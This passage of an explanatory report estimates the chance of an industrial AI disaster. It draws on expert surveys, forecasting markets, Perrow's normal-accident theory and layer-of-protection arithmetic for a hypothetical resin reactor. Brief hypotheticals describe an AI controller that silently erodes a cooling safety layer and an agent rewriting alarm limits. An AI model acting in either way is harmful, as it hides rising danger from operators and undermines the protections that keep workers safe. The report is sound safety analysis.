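Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and use 10 percent only as a convenient reference level. They also warn against combining the 18 risks, which overlap and probably rise and fall together. The researchers didn't ask for the joint probability. Treating the risks as independent, with a 10 percent chance each, would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

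The experts also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable. Manufacturing was among the less vulnerable, with typical ratings of 2 to 3 out of 5, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that this category also included farms, mines and building firms. Power and water companies were grouped with shops and warehouses. Ratings for such mixed categories are a poor guide to how vulnerable a refinery is. Vulnerability also depended partly on how much a sector uses AI, so manufacturing's rating could rise as factories adopt more of it.

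### Metaculus and Manifold

The forecasting site Metaculus combines volunteers' predictions. Two of its users, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), asked whether, by the end of 2024, people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for more than $1 billion in damage to a G20 country's infrastructure. This scenario is close to Gartner's, but with an attacker instead of a misconfiguration. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1 percent chance. No such disaster happened, and the question resolved to "No" in January 2025.

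In October 2025, the site listed two open questions about AI malfunctions before 2032 alongside dschwarz and will_aldred's. Forecasters gave an 80 percent chance that a malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a 40 percent chance that one would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage.

Both forecasts were once lower. An earlier copy of Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* shows a median of 75 percent and a mean of 64 percent for the smaller event, from 135 forecasters. For the larger event, Metaculus had a median of 25 percent from 36 forecasters, few enough that a handful of new ones can change the figure noticeably.

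The rules require an AI system to behave unexpectedly, so a disaster that somebody ordered it to cause doesn't count. They also exclude disasters that result from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI, and almost all plant accidents involve some negligence. If an AI model had set off the Louisville explosion and enough people had died, the missing alarms and undersized relief system might still have disqualified it. A forecast of 80 percent looks very high under a literal reading of these rules, and some forecasters may have focused more on the title than on the rules.

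Manifold is a similar website where users bet play money and the prices serve as probabilities. In a copy from July 2025, Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* showed a 15 percent chance of an incident by the end of 2025, 34 percent by the end of 2026 and 71 percent by the end of 2030. The market counts each death as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths equal $1 billion.

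The market also requires that the incident would not have happened without the AI, as does the definition of an industrial AI disaster. But it excludes simple models with a narrow purpose, such as those that recognise speech. It might well exclude the small trained controller in the resin plant for this reason, even if the controller blew up the reactor and killed 100 people. The market does include an AI-led cyberattack that brings down a service like Gmail, and a chatbot that talks 100 people into suicide.

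Its prices also follow an odd pattern, rising from 53 percent by the end of 2028 to only 55 percent by the end of 2029, and then to 71 percent a year later. They imply that if nothing has happened by the end of 2028, the chance of an incident in 2029 is about 4 percent, but if 2029 is also quiet, the chance in 2030 is about 36 percent. It is hard to think of a reason for this jump, and probably too few people were trading to keep the prices for different years consistent. Elsewhere on Manifold, traders at one point considered an AI disaster with at least 10,000 deaths slightly more likely than one with at least 1,000, which is impossible because any disaster that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one.

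### How much the threshold matters

Expressed as steady yearly rates, the forecasts fall into two groups. The rates run from the date of each forecast to its deadline.

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | 62% | 3.9% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | Same | 70% | 4.8% |
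| Forecasting Research Institute, public | Same | Same | 35% | 1.7% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2031 | 80% | 23% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | End of 2031 | 40% | 8% |
| Manifold, July 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2030 | 71% | 20% |

The two forecasts with a threshold of $1 billion imply rates of 20 percent a year or more, and the rest imply 8 percent or less. Metaculus's dollar threshold is a hundredth of LEAP's, so many events would qualify for Metaculus's forecast but not for LEAP's. A blackout or a failed software update can easily cost $1 billion without killing anyone. The thresholds for deaths are closer, with LEAP's half of Metaculus's.

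The difference in dollar thresholds could explain the gap between the two forecasts. If disasters happen at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ᵐ, where *m* is the average number expected in the period. Metaculus's 80 percent corresponds to an *m* of 1.61, and LEAP's 16 percent, for roughly the same deadline, corresponds to 0.17. The forecasts would therefore agree if events above the Metaculus threshold were about ten times as common as events above LEAP's, which is plausible because LEAP's threshold is a hundred times higher.

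The Metaculus forecasters, however, seem to expect a smaller difference. Their 40 percent for the larger event corresponds to an *m* of 0.51, which implies that disasters are still about a third as common when the threshold is 200 times as high in dollars and ten times as high in deaths. On that pattern, raising the threshold from $1 billion to $100 billion would reduce the 80 percent to about 45 percent. The earlier forecasts of 75 and 25 percent give about 30 percent. Both results are well above 16 percent.

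The dollar threshold probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it. The rules on causes make the rest harder to explain, because LEAP includes cyberattacks and other deliberate harm, while Metaculus excludes them. Perhaps the people who choose to forecast AI malfunctions on Metaculus expect more of them. They may also not have compared their two answers very carefully.

### How reliable the forecasts are

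*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting, names three common weaknesses of expert surveys: question framing, the selection of experts, and anchoring, in which numbers people have already seen influence their answers. The Delphi method is especially prone to anchoring because it shows people the group's earlier answers. Saeri and colleagues defend the practice, saying that anonymous rounds reduce the influence of high-status colleagues and let people correct misunderstandings.

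The researchers worry more about selection bias, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may well be more concerned than their colleagues. Of the 826 experts whose responses to invitations they could track, 163 completed the survey, and other participants nominated themselves. The researchers still chose specialists because generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They add that their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, but this is a weak defence, because forecasts of 8 and 80 percent are also within a factor of ten and would justify very different precautions.

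LEAP is less open to this objection because its superforecasters, whom researchers selected for their accuracy, gave 70 percent, compared with the specialists' 62 percent. Earlier research found that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, so the specialists' figure alone might have reflected the fears of people who think about AI all day. The public's lower figure is harder to interpret, since it could reflect either good sense or a lack of information.

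Few participants in either study seem to know industrial plants. The Delphi study required experts to have either at least two years in a relevant role, such as at an AI laboratory, university or policy institute, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. An engineer who had spent 30 years designing safety systems for refineries might know little about language models but would know how often relief valves stick. Such an engineer would probably have met neither criterion.

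When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the panel in *Introducing LEAP*, a reader asked about the choice of questions. A staff member replied that the institute usually studies risks in separate projects, so that it can recruit people who know in detail how a particular harm would happen. This is sensible, and it suggests that LEAP's answer on infrastructure is best read as the view of well-informed outsiders.

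Vague rules about what counts as caused by AI can matter even more than the choice of experts. Two forecasters could agree about everything that will happen by 2050 and still give very different probabilities because they disagree about which events AI caused. One Delphi participant wrote that AI-enhanced drones had already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war in Ukraine. Another blamed AI for the Boeing crashes, presumably those of two 737 MAX airliners, which killed 346 people. The flight-control software in those aircraft followed fixed rules and wasn't trained on data, so it wasn't AI by the definition used here. But anyone who counts it as AI must conclude that a disaster well above LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths happened years ago.

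Such rules differ widely between two Manifold markets. In Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, the AI must be the primary cause, meaning legally or morally at fault. That would exclude many accidents in which the AI's output was a necessary cause but a manager was to blame. Manifold's *MIT AI Risk Initiative* market, which runs to the end of 2035, is much broader. It resolves to "Yes" if a fleet of self-driving cars kills 1,000 people over several years and the AI gets the blame, even if the cars are safer than human drivers and so save lives overall.

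*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a mistake in how the institute reported a question about the speed of AI progress. The institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events, but it reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. The author also thinks that many panellists misunderstood the question because it was long and complicated. The institute corrected its report. The question behind the 62 percent is much simpler, so a similar confusion is less likely there.

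Nobody can yet tell whether any of these forecasters are well calibrated on AI disasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about a tenth of the events they rate at 10 percent happen. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments on geopolitics, where such outcomes are plentiful, but there are almost none for large AI disasters. The expired Metaculus question helps very little, because a forecaster who said 10 percent and one who said 1 percent would both have expected a "No".

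LEAP's forecast will take a long time to test. If the true rate is 3.9 percent a year, the chance of ten years without a disaster is 67 percent, compared with 90 percent if the rate is 1 percent a year. A decade without a disaster would be only weak evidence for the lower rate. The Metaculus forecast is easier to check. It implies only a 20 percent chance of reaching 2032 without a $1 billion malfunction, so if none has happened by then, that would be stronger evidence that the forecast was too high.

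## Whether accident theory makes such disasters unavoidable

Some writers argue from how accidents happen rather than from forecasts. They usually start with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He concluded that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. If he is right, and if AI makes more plants resemble those technologies, an industrial AI disaster is unavoidable in the long run, though it could take anywhere from five years to five thousand.

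### Perrow's argument

In outline, Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984) argues that systems with two properties will eventually have accidents. First, small failures can combine in ways that nobody thought of, and for a while the operators can't work out what is going on. Second, the operators can't stop the process or isolate the damaged part, so the trouble spreads before they understand it. Parts fail in every system, and engineers can add backups only for the failures they think of. On this account, better training doesn't prevent these accidents either, because nobody knows in advance what to train for.

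Perrow calls the property that hides faults interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in unplanned or unfamiliar ways that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. A large, sophisticated system can have little of it. Perrow counts universities as complex, but not fighter aircraft production, where one step follows another as planned. Complexity is also a matter of degree, since even in complex systems most interactions are planned and visible.

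One of his examples is an oil tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a sunken wreck near New Orleans. The wreck happened to gash the tanker beside the pump room. Oil seeped into the room, thinned in the heat and leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew had no reason to connect a slight bump with an engine-room fire, and they spread the fire by spraying water on burning oil.

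The coated probe in the resin reactor is a poor example of interactive complexity, because engineers already know that a shared sensor can disable two protection layers. Suppose instead that the probes are clean and separate, and that the model holds 150 °C with as little water as possible, as the company wanted. For months the water flows through the jacket so slowly that silt settles in it. The model compensates by opening the valve slightly further each week, so the temperature stays correct and nobody notices. Then a batch runs hot for some ordinary reason. The safety system trips on time and floods the jacket, but the silt blocks much of the flow and insulates the steel. The model has weakened a protection layer that has its own sensor, logic and valves, even though every instrument in the plant is working.

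Tight coupling means that there is little slack between one event and the next, so there is no time to recover. Perrow lists six signs of it, and the resin reactor has all of them to some extent.

| Sign of tight coupling | In the resin reactor |
|---|---|
| The process can't wait | The reaction gives off heat whether or not anyone is ready |
| The order of steps is fixed | Cooling has to keep pace with the reaction and can't come later |
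| Only one method reaches the goal | The water jacket is the only means of removing heat |
| There is little slack | A few minutes without enough cooling may be too many |
| Backups exist only by design | The relief valve helps only if somebody chose the right size |
| Substitutes are scarce | Nobody can improvise a second water supply during a runaway |

The operators can't pause a runaway reaction to think, as they could an assembly line, so they would have to discover the silt and deal with it in the time it takes the pressure to rise.

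### What AI adds

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI applications may be even more prone to such accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Neural networks are opaque, so nobody can prove how they will behave or test them in every situation. After an error, investigators may not know whether to blame a sensor, the training data or something else. Operators may not even recognise a near miss, and so lose the chance to learn from it before an accident happens. Maas adds that AI acts too fast for people to intervene, and that its owners have other aims besides safety, especially when they face competitors.

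Maas's point about opacity applies to the resin plant without much change, but his point about speed applies less well, because a faster model can't make resin heat up faster and conventional controllers were already quicker than people. Speed matters more with an agent that could rewrite hundreds of alarm limits in an afternoon. Maas also expects less trouble where people have time to check a decision before it does irreversible harm, and where everyone involved wants reliable operation. He names critical infrastructure as a field with that shared interest, so his case is stronger for battlefields than for power stations.

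Software that learns can also fail in ways that older controllers can't. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe "bursting", a failure that engineers saw in the 1970s and 1980s in adaptive controllers, which keep updating their estimates of how a plant responds. While a plant runs steadily, its data contain little information about how it would respond to a change. The estimates slowly drift until a controller that has worked well for a long time suddenly starts to oscillate, which would baffle an operator who didn't know about bursting. The oscillation supplies the missing information, and the controller settles down again.

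The resin company could avoid bursting by not updating the model after training, but the model would then become outdated as the plant ages, so the operators would have something new to monitor either way.

Williams and Yampolskiy propose judging an AI component partly by whether people could intervene in time. That depends on how long its output takes to have an effect, how much of the system's state operators can see, how often they look, and whether they can correct the fault. The resin plant does poorly on visibility, but it would do well on correction if a conventional controller could take over at once and the jacket were clear.

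*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) concludes that a normal accident involving AI is "only a matter of time". It rates the AI of its day as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another, and it expects the coupling to tighten. The paper mostly considers connections between models, but a single model that controls a reactor is already part of a tightly coupled system, because the reactor is tightly coupled. However, the paper's chart of Perrow's categories shows most manufacturing as loosely coupled and fairly simple, so Perrow's argument applies much better to nuclear and chemical plants than to factories in general.

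AI can also make a plant simpler to understand or give it more slack. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen, which loosens the coupling by making the software wait for a person's approval. That works only if the person considers the decision before approving it. Maas says that Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war trusted their semi-autonomous defences, which shot down friendly aircraft, without question. His suggestions include restricting a system's autonomy outside the conditions it was meant for, and using different designs at different sites so that one flaw doesn't affect them all. He also thinks future AI might detect a developing failure. In the resin plant, a second model that compared the valve's position with the heat removed could have detected the silt within weeks.

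### Organisations that seem to escape

Perrow's best-known critics studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. The central figures were Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley, and the psychologist Karl Weick. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes how researchers in this school studied the operators of nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid. Roberts considered an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but didn't.

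Perrow thought large organisations faced a dilemma. Tight coupling requires central control because everyone has to act in step, but complexity requires local control because only the people on the spot can see what is wrong. The Berkeley school replied that an organisation can have both if its staff share priorities and training, because operators then make their own decisions in much the same way. Weick's list of common traits also includes redundancy, constant practice (often in simulators) and only limited learning by trial and error.

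Dietterich concludes that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must work as such an organisation. For the resin company, this might mean that any operator can return the reactor to conventional control without asking a manager, and that somebody investigates when the valve creeps open, even if the temperature is still on target.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) doubt that the Berkeley cases refute Perrow. They point out that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would pass Roberts's test, and that aircraft carriers have a relatively high rate of landing accidents. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. This is a good objection, but it doesn't address the nuclear plants on Dietterich's list, which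 Perrow considered both complex and tightly coupled.

La Porte and a colleague's most important point for AI is that people in high-reliability organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing. A company that installs a neural network doesn't have that knowledge of the system, and its supplier may not either. The company can copy the drills and culture of high-reliability organisations, but not easily the understanding that made them work.

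The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the armed forces took safety seriously and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan still found many close calls, and judged that they fitted Perrow's theory better. Maas, who draws on this work, describes how tight links between warning satellites, airborne bombers and command posts let small faults grow into major false alarms. But none of those alarms started a war, so optimists can take the same history as evidence that the defences worked.

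### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and one of Dulac's co-authors, accepts that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous but denies that they make accidents inevitable. Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow concluded otherwise because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. They agree with him that extra safety devices can backfire. For example, in 1966 part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, which designers had added for safety, broke off and blocked the coolant.

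However, they consider backups among the least effective ways to make a plant safe, and prefer to remove the hazard by using a less dangerous material, a simpler design or looser coupling. The resin company could feed in its ingredients slowly, so that the vessel never holds enough unreacted material for a runaway reaction and the silt is only a maintenance problem. Designers can also limit the harm from an accident without knowing its cause, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

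In Leveson's approach, an accident is a failure of control, and it can happen even when every component works as specified. Her method, system-theoretic process analysis, models the plant, its staff and its managers as controllers and feedback loops. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that researchers have considered using it for AI. The analyst starts from the loss to be avoided, here an explosion, and works back to the hazard, a reaction that produces heat faster than the jacket can remove it. The analyst then asks which commands could bring the plant into that state, and what the controllers would need to know to avoid it. A command to save water could do so, and nobody in the plant measures how much heat the jacket could remove in an emergency. An analyst who never thought of silt would therefore still have reason to recommend a minimum flow and a regular cooling test.

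This is a strong reply to the claim that such accidents will happen whatever designers do. But someone has to do the analysis, repeat it when the model changes, and persuade the company to pay for the result. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that companies choose tightly coupled designs because these are often more efficient.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people knew about the hazards behind Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* but didn't act on them, so these were not freak accidents that nobody could have foreseen. Perrow largely agreed. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he blamed all three disasters on serious management failures and contrasted them with normal accidents. Bianchi and colleagues' claim that Chernobyl confirms his theory is therefore weak.

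An industrial AI disaster could easily be of this more ordinary kind, like the explosion in Louisville. Preventable disasters still happen, so proof that good engineering could prevent one is only partly reassuring.

### The argument from slow adoption

This matters only in plants that give AI some influence over the process, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such use to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with earlier technologies, whose adoption was slow and uncertain. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Adoption should be even slower where a mistake can kill, because operators want evidence that a system works and regulators can require it.

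Slow adoption limits the number of exposed plants and gives engineers time to learn. Williams and Yampolskiy define the "knowledge gap" as the difference between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it. They attribute the falling accident rates of mature technologies to this gap closing. If a few plants run AI controllers for ten years before the rest follow, the rest can avoid the early plants' mistakes.

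The argument relies heavily on caution and regulation. Kroll and colleagues also deny that AI is wholly novel, but they draw a gloomier lesson, because familiar technologies have had terrible accidents too. Their example from aviation, one of the most closely regulated industries, is the Boeing 737 MAX. Business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for a new subsystem. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the airliner's version had important differences that nobody explained to pilots.

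AI may also enter a plant without anyone deciding to adopt it. For instance, a company might replace a worn-out part with a device that has AI built in, which CISA told owners to expect. An agent on the office network that drafts new alarm settings might never go through a safety review. Robert M. Lee describes AI moving into the control loop, which suggests that caution is already weakening in places, although a few early deployments are also consistent with slow adoption.

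Even if most companies are careful, the first disaster is likely to come from one that isn't. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence that the risk is low this year, but much weaker evidence that it will still be low in 2040.

### From unavoidable to soon

Perrow called normal accidents uncommon, even rare. He wrote that the term was "not a statement of frequency", and compared such accidents with death, which is normal although each of us dies only once. Later summaries can give a different impression. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, says that in his view complexity and tight coupling make a major accident more probable over time, whatever people do about safety. The total chance of an accident does rise over time, but it would do so even if the risk each year stayed the same.

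Shrivastava and colleagues, who tried to reconcile Perrow with the Berkeley school, wrote that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" (quoted in Williams and Yampolskiy). For example, a plant that closes after 40 years will probably never have an accident that happens on average once in 10,000 years.

A disaster is also not certain in the long run unless the yearly risk stays high enough. If the 2 percent yearly chance used earlier as an illustration fell by a tenth every year as engineers learned, the yearly risks would add up to only 0.02 ÷ 0.1, or 20 percent, and the chance that a disaster ever happens would be about 18 percent. The claim that disaster is inevitable therefore assumes that learning stalls. One reason to expect this, which Perrow gives, is that many safety measures add complexity of their own. But *Normal Accidents* also contains a counterexample in air traffic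 control, where he thought better organisation and technology had reduced both complexity and coupling.

The risk can also rise while nothing seems to be wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which staff gradually abandon written procedures because the shortcuts work. Operators who have watched the resin model get everything right for three years will probably stop checking it. Perrow quotes an engineer who feared, after a catastrophic failure at the plant, that "time will erode the memory" as people changed jobs. With AI, the company may also change the model, so some of what the operators learned about the old one no longer applies.

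A good safety record doesn't show when a disaster will happen either. Perrow wrote in the original book that petrochemical plants had "contributed very little to human suffering" compared with other disasters. The deadliest accident he listed was an explosion in Germany in 1921 that killed 550 people. In December 1984, the year the book came out, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands. Perrow had explained why some plants are more dangerous than others, but he did not try to estimate how often their protection layers fail, how often several fail together, or how many such plants there are. Nobody can estimate the date or probability of a disaster without those numbers.

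## Calculating the risk for one plant and for many

Process engineers routinely use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often a fault will get past every protection layer. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), two of the method's originators, William Bridges and Art Dowell, guess that companies have carried out several million of these analyses. With reasonable figures for the resin reactor, the method gives one explosion in a million years. Judging whether such a low figure is credible is much harder than calculating it.

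### Multiplying the layers

The analyst considers one fault and one bad outcome at a time, and multiplies the yearly frequency of the fault by the probability that each layer fails when the plant needs it:

accident frequency = frequency of the fault × P₁ × P₂ × P₃ …

Suppose the trained model in the resin plant sends an unsafe command to the cooling valve once in ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, the automatic trip fails one time in a hundred, and so does the relief valve. Multiplying these figures gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 explosions a year. The figures are illustrative, although the failure rates for the three layers of protection are close to the values engineers normally assume.

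This model isn't especially good, since it makes a dangerous mistake every decade. Almost all the safety comes from the other layers.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the relief valve is more likely to stick in plants where the trip is also broken, the true frequency is higher than the product. Bridges and Dowell consider independence a fundamental rule. They say that when layers share a component, the analyst has to use an event tree or a fault tree, diagrams that trace how failures combine, instead of LOPA. They also don't let an analyst count the same shift of operators twice.

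The AI's mistakes must be fairly rare too, or multiplying will overstate the risk. Suppose the AI gave ten unsafe commands a year, only the trip could prevent an accident, and the trip had a 1 percent chance of being broken at any given time. If the company tests the trip once a year, a failure lasts six months on average, so the trip breaks about twice a century. An unsafe command would usually come within weeks of each failure, so accidents would also happen about twice a century. Multiplying gives 10 × 0.01 accidents a year, or ten a century, which is five times too high.

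### When one error removes several layers

Suppose the resin company wants to avoid the problem of coated probes. It installs a second trained model that estimates the temperature of the contents from other measurements, such as the flow and temperature of the outgoing water, and feeds the estimate to both the controller and the alarm. Then a batch behaves unlike anything in the training data, and the estimate is far too low. This causes the controller to close the cooling valve and also keeps the alarm silent, so the operator, who would have responded to an alarm nine times out of ten, is not alerted.

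The operator's probability of failure then rises from 0.1 to 1. If the company has also connected the estimate to the trip, the trip's probability of failure rises from 0.01 to 1, and the relief valve is the only protection left.

| Layers that still work | Calculation | One explosion in |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, trip and relief valve | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1,000,000 years |
| Trip and relief valve | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 100,000 years |
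| Relief valve | 0.1 × 0.01 | 1,000 years |

The lower rows assume that every unsafe command comes from the shared estimate, which is pessimistic. But even if only one unsafe command in 20 comes from an error that also disables the alarm and the trip, those commands alone would cause 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005 explosions a year. The other 19 in 20 add less than 0.000001. The total is about one explosion in 20,000 years, some 50 times the original figure, and a better trip would hardly reduce it.

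Engineers who write about AI in such systems therefore focus on keeping it out of the last layers of protection. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends leaving machine learning out of the "guards" that detect when a system is about to leave its safe range, and checking that a guard and an AI-based sensor can't both fail from the same cause. In *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* (2026), the process-automation consultant Koelemij argues that an AI should never be "both optimizer and protector" and should not be able to change trip settings or shutdown logic.

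The process industry's safety rules also limit how much risk reduction an engineer can credit to the ordinary control system. On Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, the engineer Ed Marszal explains that the system can count as reducing risk at most tenfold when it serves as a protection layer. A company therefore can't claim that an AI in its control system replaces the safety trip, however good the AI is.

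Common-cause failure can be quantified. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) in the United States has developed a framework for estimating how often one fault disables several parts of a digital control system. For a trained model, the numbers such a framework needs are difficult to find.

### Ten thousand plants

If accidents in different plants are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−rate × plants × years)

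where the rate is the yearly frequency for a single plant. Ten thousand plants over five years give 50,000 plant-years. The chances for the resin reactor's three rates are as follows.

| One explosion per plant in | Chance at one plant in five years | Average number at 10,000 plants | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 years | 0.0005% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 100,000 years | 0.005% | 0.5 | 39% |
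| 1,000 years | 0.5% | 50 | Almost 100% |

In the last row, a plant manager and an expert who watches the whole industry can both be right when the manager says an explosion at that plant in the next five years is very unlikely and the expert says one somewhere in the industry is nearly inevitable.

The situation in the last row couldn't continue for long, however, because ten reactors would explode every year and owners would surely disconnect the models well before the five years were up. A more plausible danger is that a small number of plants are poorly protected. If 9,900 plants have all their layers and 100 have only the relief valve, the chance of at least one explosion in five years is 42 percent. Those 100 plants account for about nine-tenths of the expected explosions, so a survey that found excellent protection in 99 plants out of 100 would miss most of the risk.

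The figure of 10,000 plants is arbitrary. Robert M. Lee's account of a few early deployments in mines and energy suggests that trained models directly control far fewer high-hazard processes today. With 100 plants and one explosion per plant in 100,000 years, the chance of at least one explosion in five years falls from 39 percent to 0.5 percent.

Not every explosion would be an industrial AI disaster, either. The one in Louisville killed two people. If only one explosion in ten were bad enough to count, the 39 percent would fall to 5 percent. But Bridges and Dowell distrust such reductions because analysts often assume that few people will be near the equipment, when people actually gather there if something goes wrong. They mention an accident at shift change where two shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers had gathered to find the fault.

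### The same model everywhere

The formula for many plants assumes that an accident at one doesn't change the probability of an accident at the others. This is reasonable for coated probes and stuck valves, but much less so if the plants use the same trained model and receive the same updates.

Suppose one supplier serves all 10,000 plants, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that a faulty update closes every cooling valve within hours. The update also disables the alarms and trips, leaving only the relief valves. If one relief valve in a hundred failed, about 100 reactors would explode.

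This averages one explosion a year, or five in five years. If the plants failed independently, the chance of at least one explosion in five years would be 99 percent. With the shared update, it is only 5 percent, because the explosions all happen together or not at all. After most five-year periods, the supplier could point to 50,000 plant-years without an accident. That record would be very weak evidence of safety, because it would amount to five years of experience with one model.

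Installing updates at a few plants first would help a great deal if the fault appears quickly. Using different designs at different sites, as Maas suggests, would too. More designs may raise the chance that something goes wrong somewhere, because there are more possible flaws, but each flaw would affect fewer plants.

On a power grid, a shutdown is the harm. An update that shuts down thousands of solar and battery sites at once could black out a region, even though calculating the risk for each site separately would reveal no problem.

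### How far the figures can be wrong

Any figure in a LOPA is usually uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, according to Bridges and Dowell. For example, companies found that the relief valve itself failed between 0.1 and 2 percent of the time. But in 1 to 4 percent of cases, somebody had left a nearby isolation valve shut, which stopped gas from entering or leaving the relief valve, even though the isolation valve was tagged as sealed open. The committee that prepared the industry's guidebook decided that engineers should assume a 10 percent failure rate for this arrangement until a site proves that it does better.

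For the resin reactor, that change alone raises the expected rate from one explosion in a million years to one in 100,000. Across 10,000 plants, the chance of at least one explosion in five years rises from 5 to 39 percent because of a valve unrelated to AI.

The analyst also can't assume that errors in the different figures will cancel out, because the same managers are responsible for every layer of protection. A company that neglects its relief valves probably neglects its trips too.

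Bridges and Dowell warn against dividing the risk by four when a runaway reaction is possible for only two hours of an eight-hour batch, because the cooling may fail in the earlier hours and nobody may notice until it is needed. The silt in the resin plant's jacket is an extreme case, since it builds up for months. Analysts can also misjudge the damage. When a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield in England in 2005, most analysts would have predicted a pool of burning liquid, but a series of explosions set fire to 20 large tanks and cost about £1 billion.

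Bridges and Dowell test such calculations by comparing the predictions for nuclear reactors with what happened. They say that the risk estimated in licensing studies was one meltdown per million reactor-years. They count five meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or eight including three that they say took place in countries without a free press. That is about one per 1,000 to 2,000 reactor-years, so they conclude that the predictions were too low by a factor of roughly a thousand.

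The comparison is probably too harsh. *Affirmative safety* (2024) gives the American requirement for reactor designs as less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years. The record is six to nine times worse than that requirement, not a thousand times worse. The worldwide count also includes reactors that American regulators never licensed. But even an error of this size matters when the calculation covers 10,000 plants.

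Bridges and Dowell conclude that a calculated frequency below one in 10,000 years is "meaningless", because mistakes by the people who run and maintain the plant will outweigh everything in the calculation. If each plant averages one explosion in 10,000 years, the chance of at least one explosion among 10,000 plants in five years is 99 percent. At one in a million years, it is 5 percent. If engineers can't tell those two rates apart, a forecaster can't use the calculation to judge whether an industrial AI disaster somewhere is unlikely or almost certain.

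The errors can also make plants look more dangerous than they are. Bridges and Dowell's firm finds that companies more often overestimate the risk, and so buy safety systems they don't need. Bridges and Dowell advise trusting comparisons between designs rather than the absolute number. For the resin company, the useful result is that it should stop using the AI's estimate for the alarm and the trip, whether the true rate is once in a million years or once in a thousand.

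### A published calculation

Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, calculated the chance of an accident when people and AI run a process together. Wen's example is a vessel that separates gas from liquid. A controller reads the pressure and adjusts the inlet valve. If the valve lets in too much, the vessel may explode.

Wen first applied LOPA to four layers of protection: the control system, the operator's intervention, the safety system and a manual shutdown. Small deviations happen all the time in such a process, so Wen set the factor for them to 1. Wen then multiplied this by the layers' failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, which gave an accident probability of one in 10 million.

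Next, Wen built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A table for each effect gives its probability for every combination of its causes. Unlike LOPA, the network can represent layers that depend on one another. It included ten technical failures, among them faulty sensors, power cuts and "model uncertainty", and 15 influences on human error, such as noise, fatigue and time pressure. The accident probability was 7.6 in a million with the most favourable values. With the least favourable, it was 110 in a million, 1,100 times the LOPA result.

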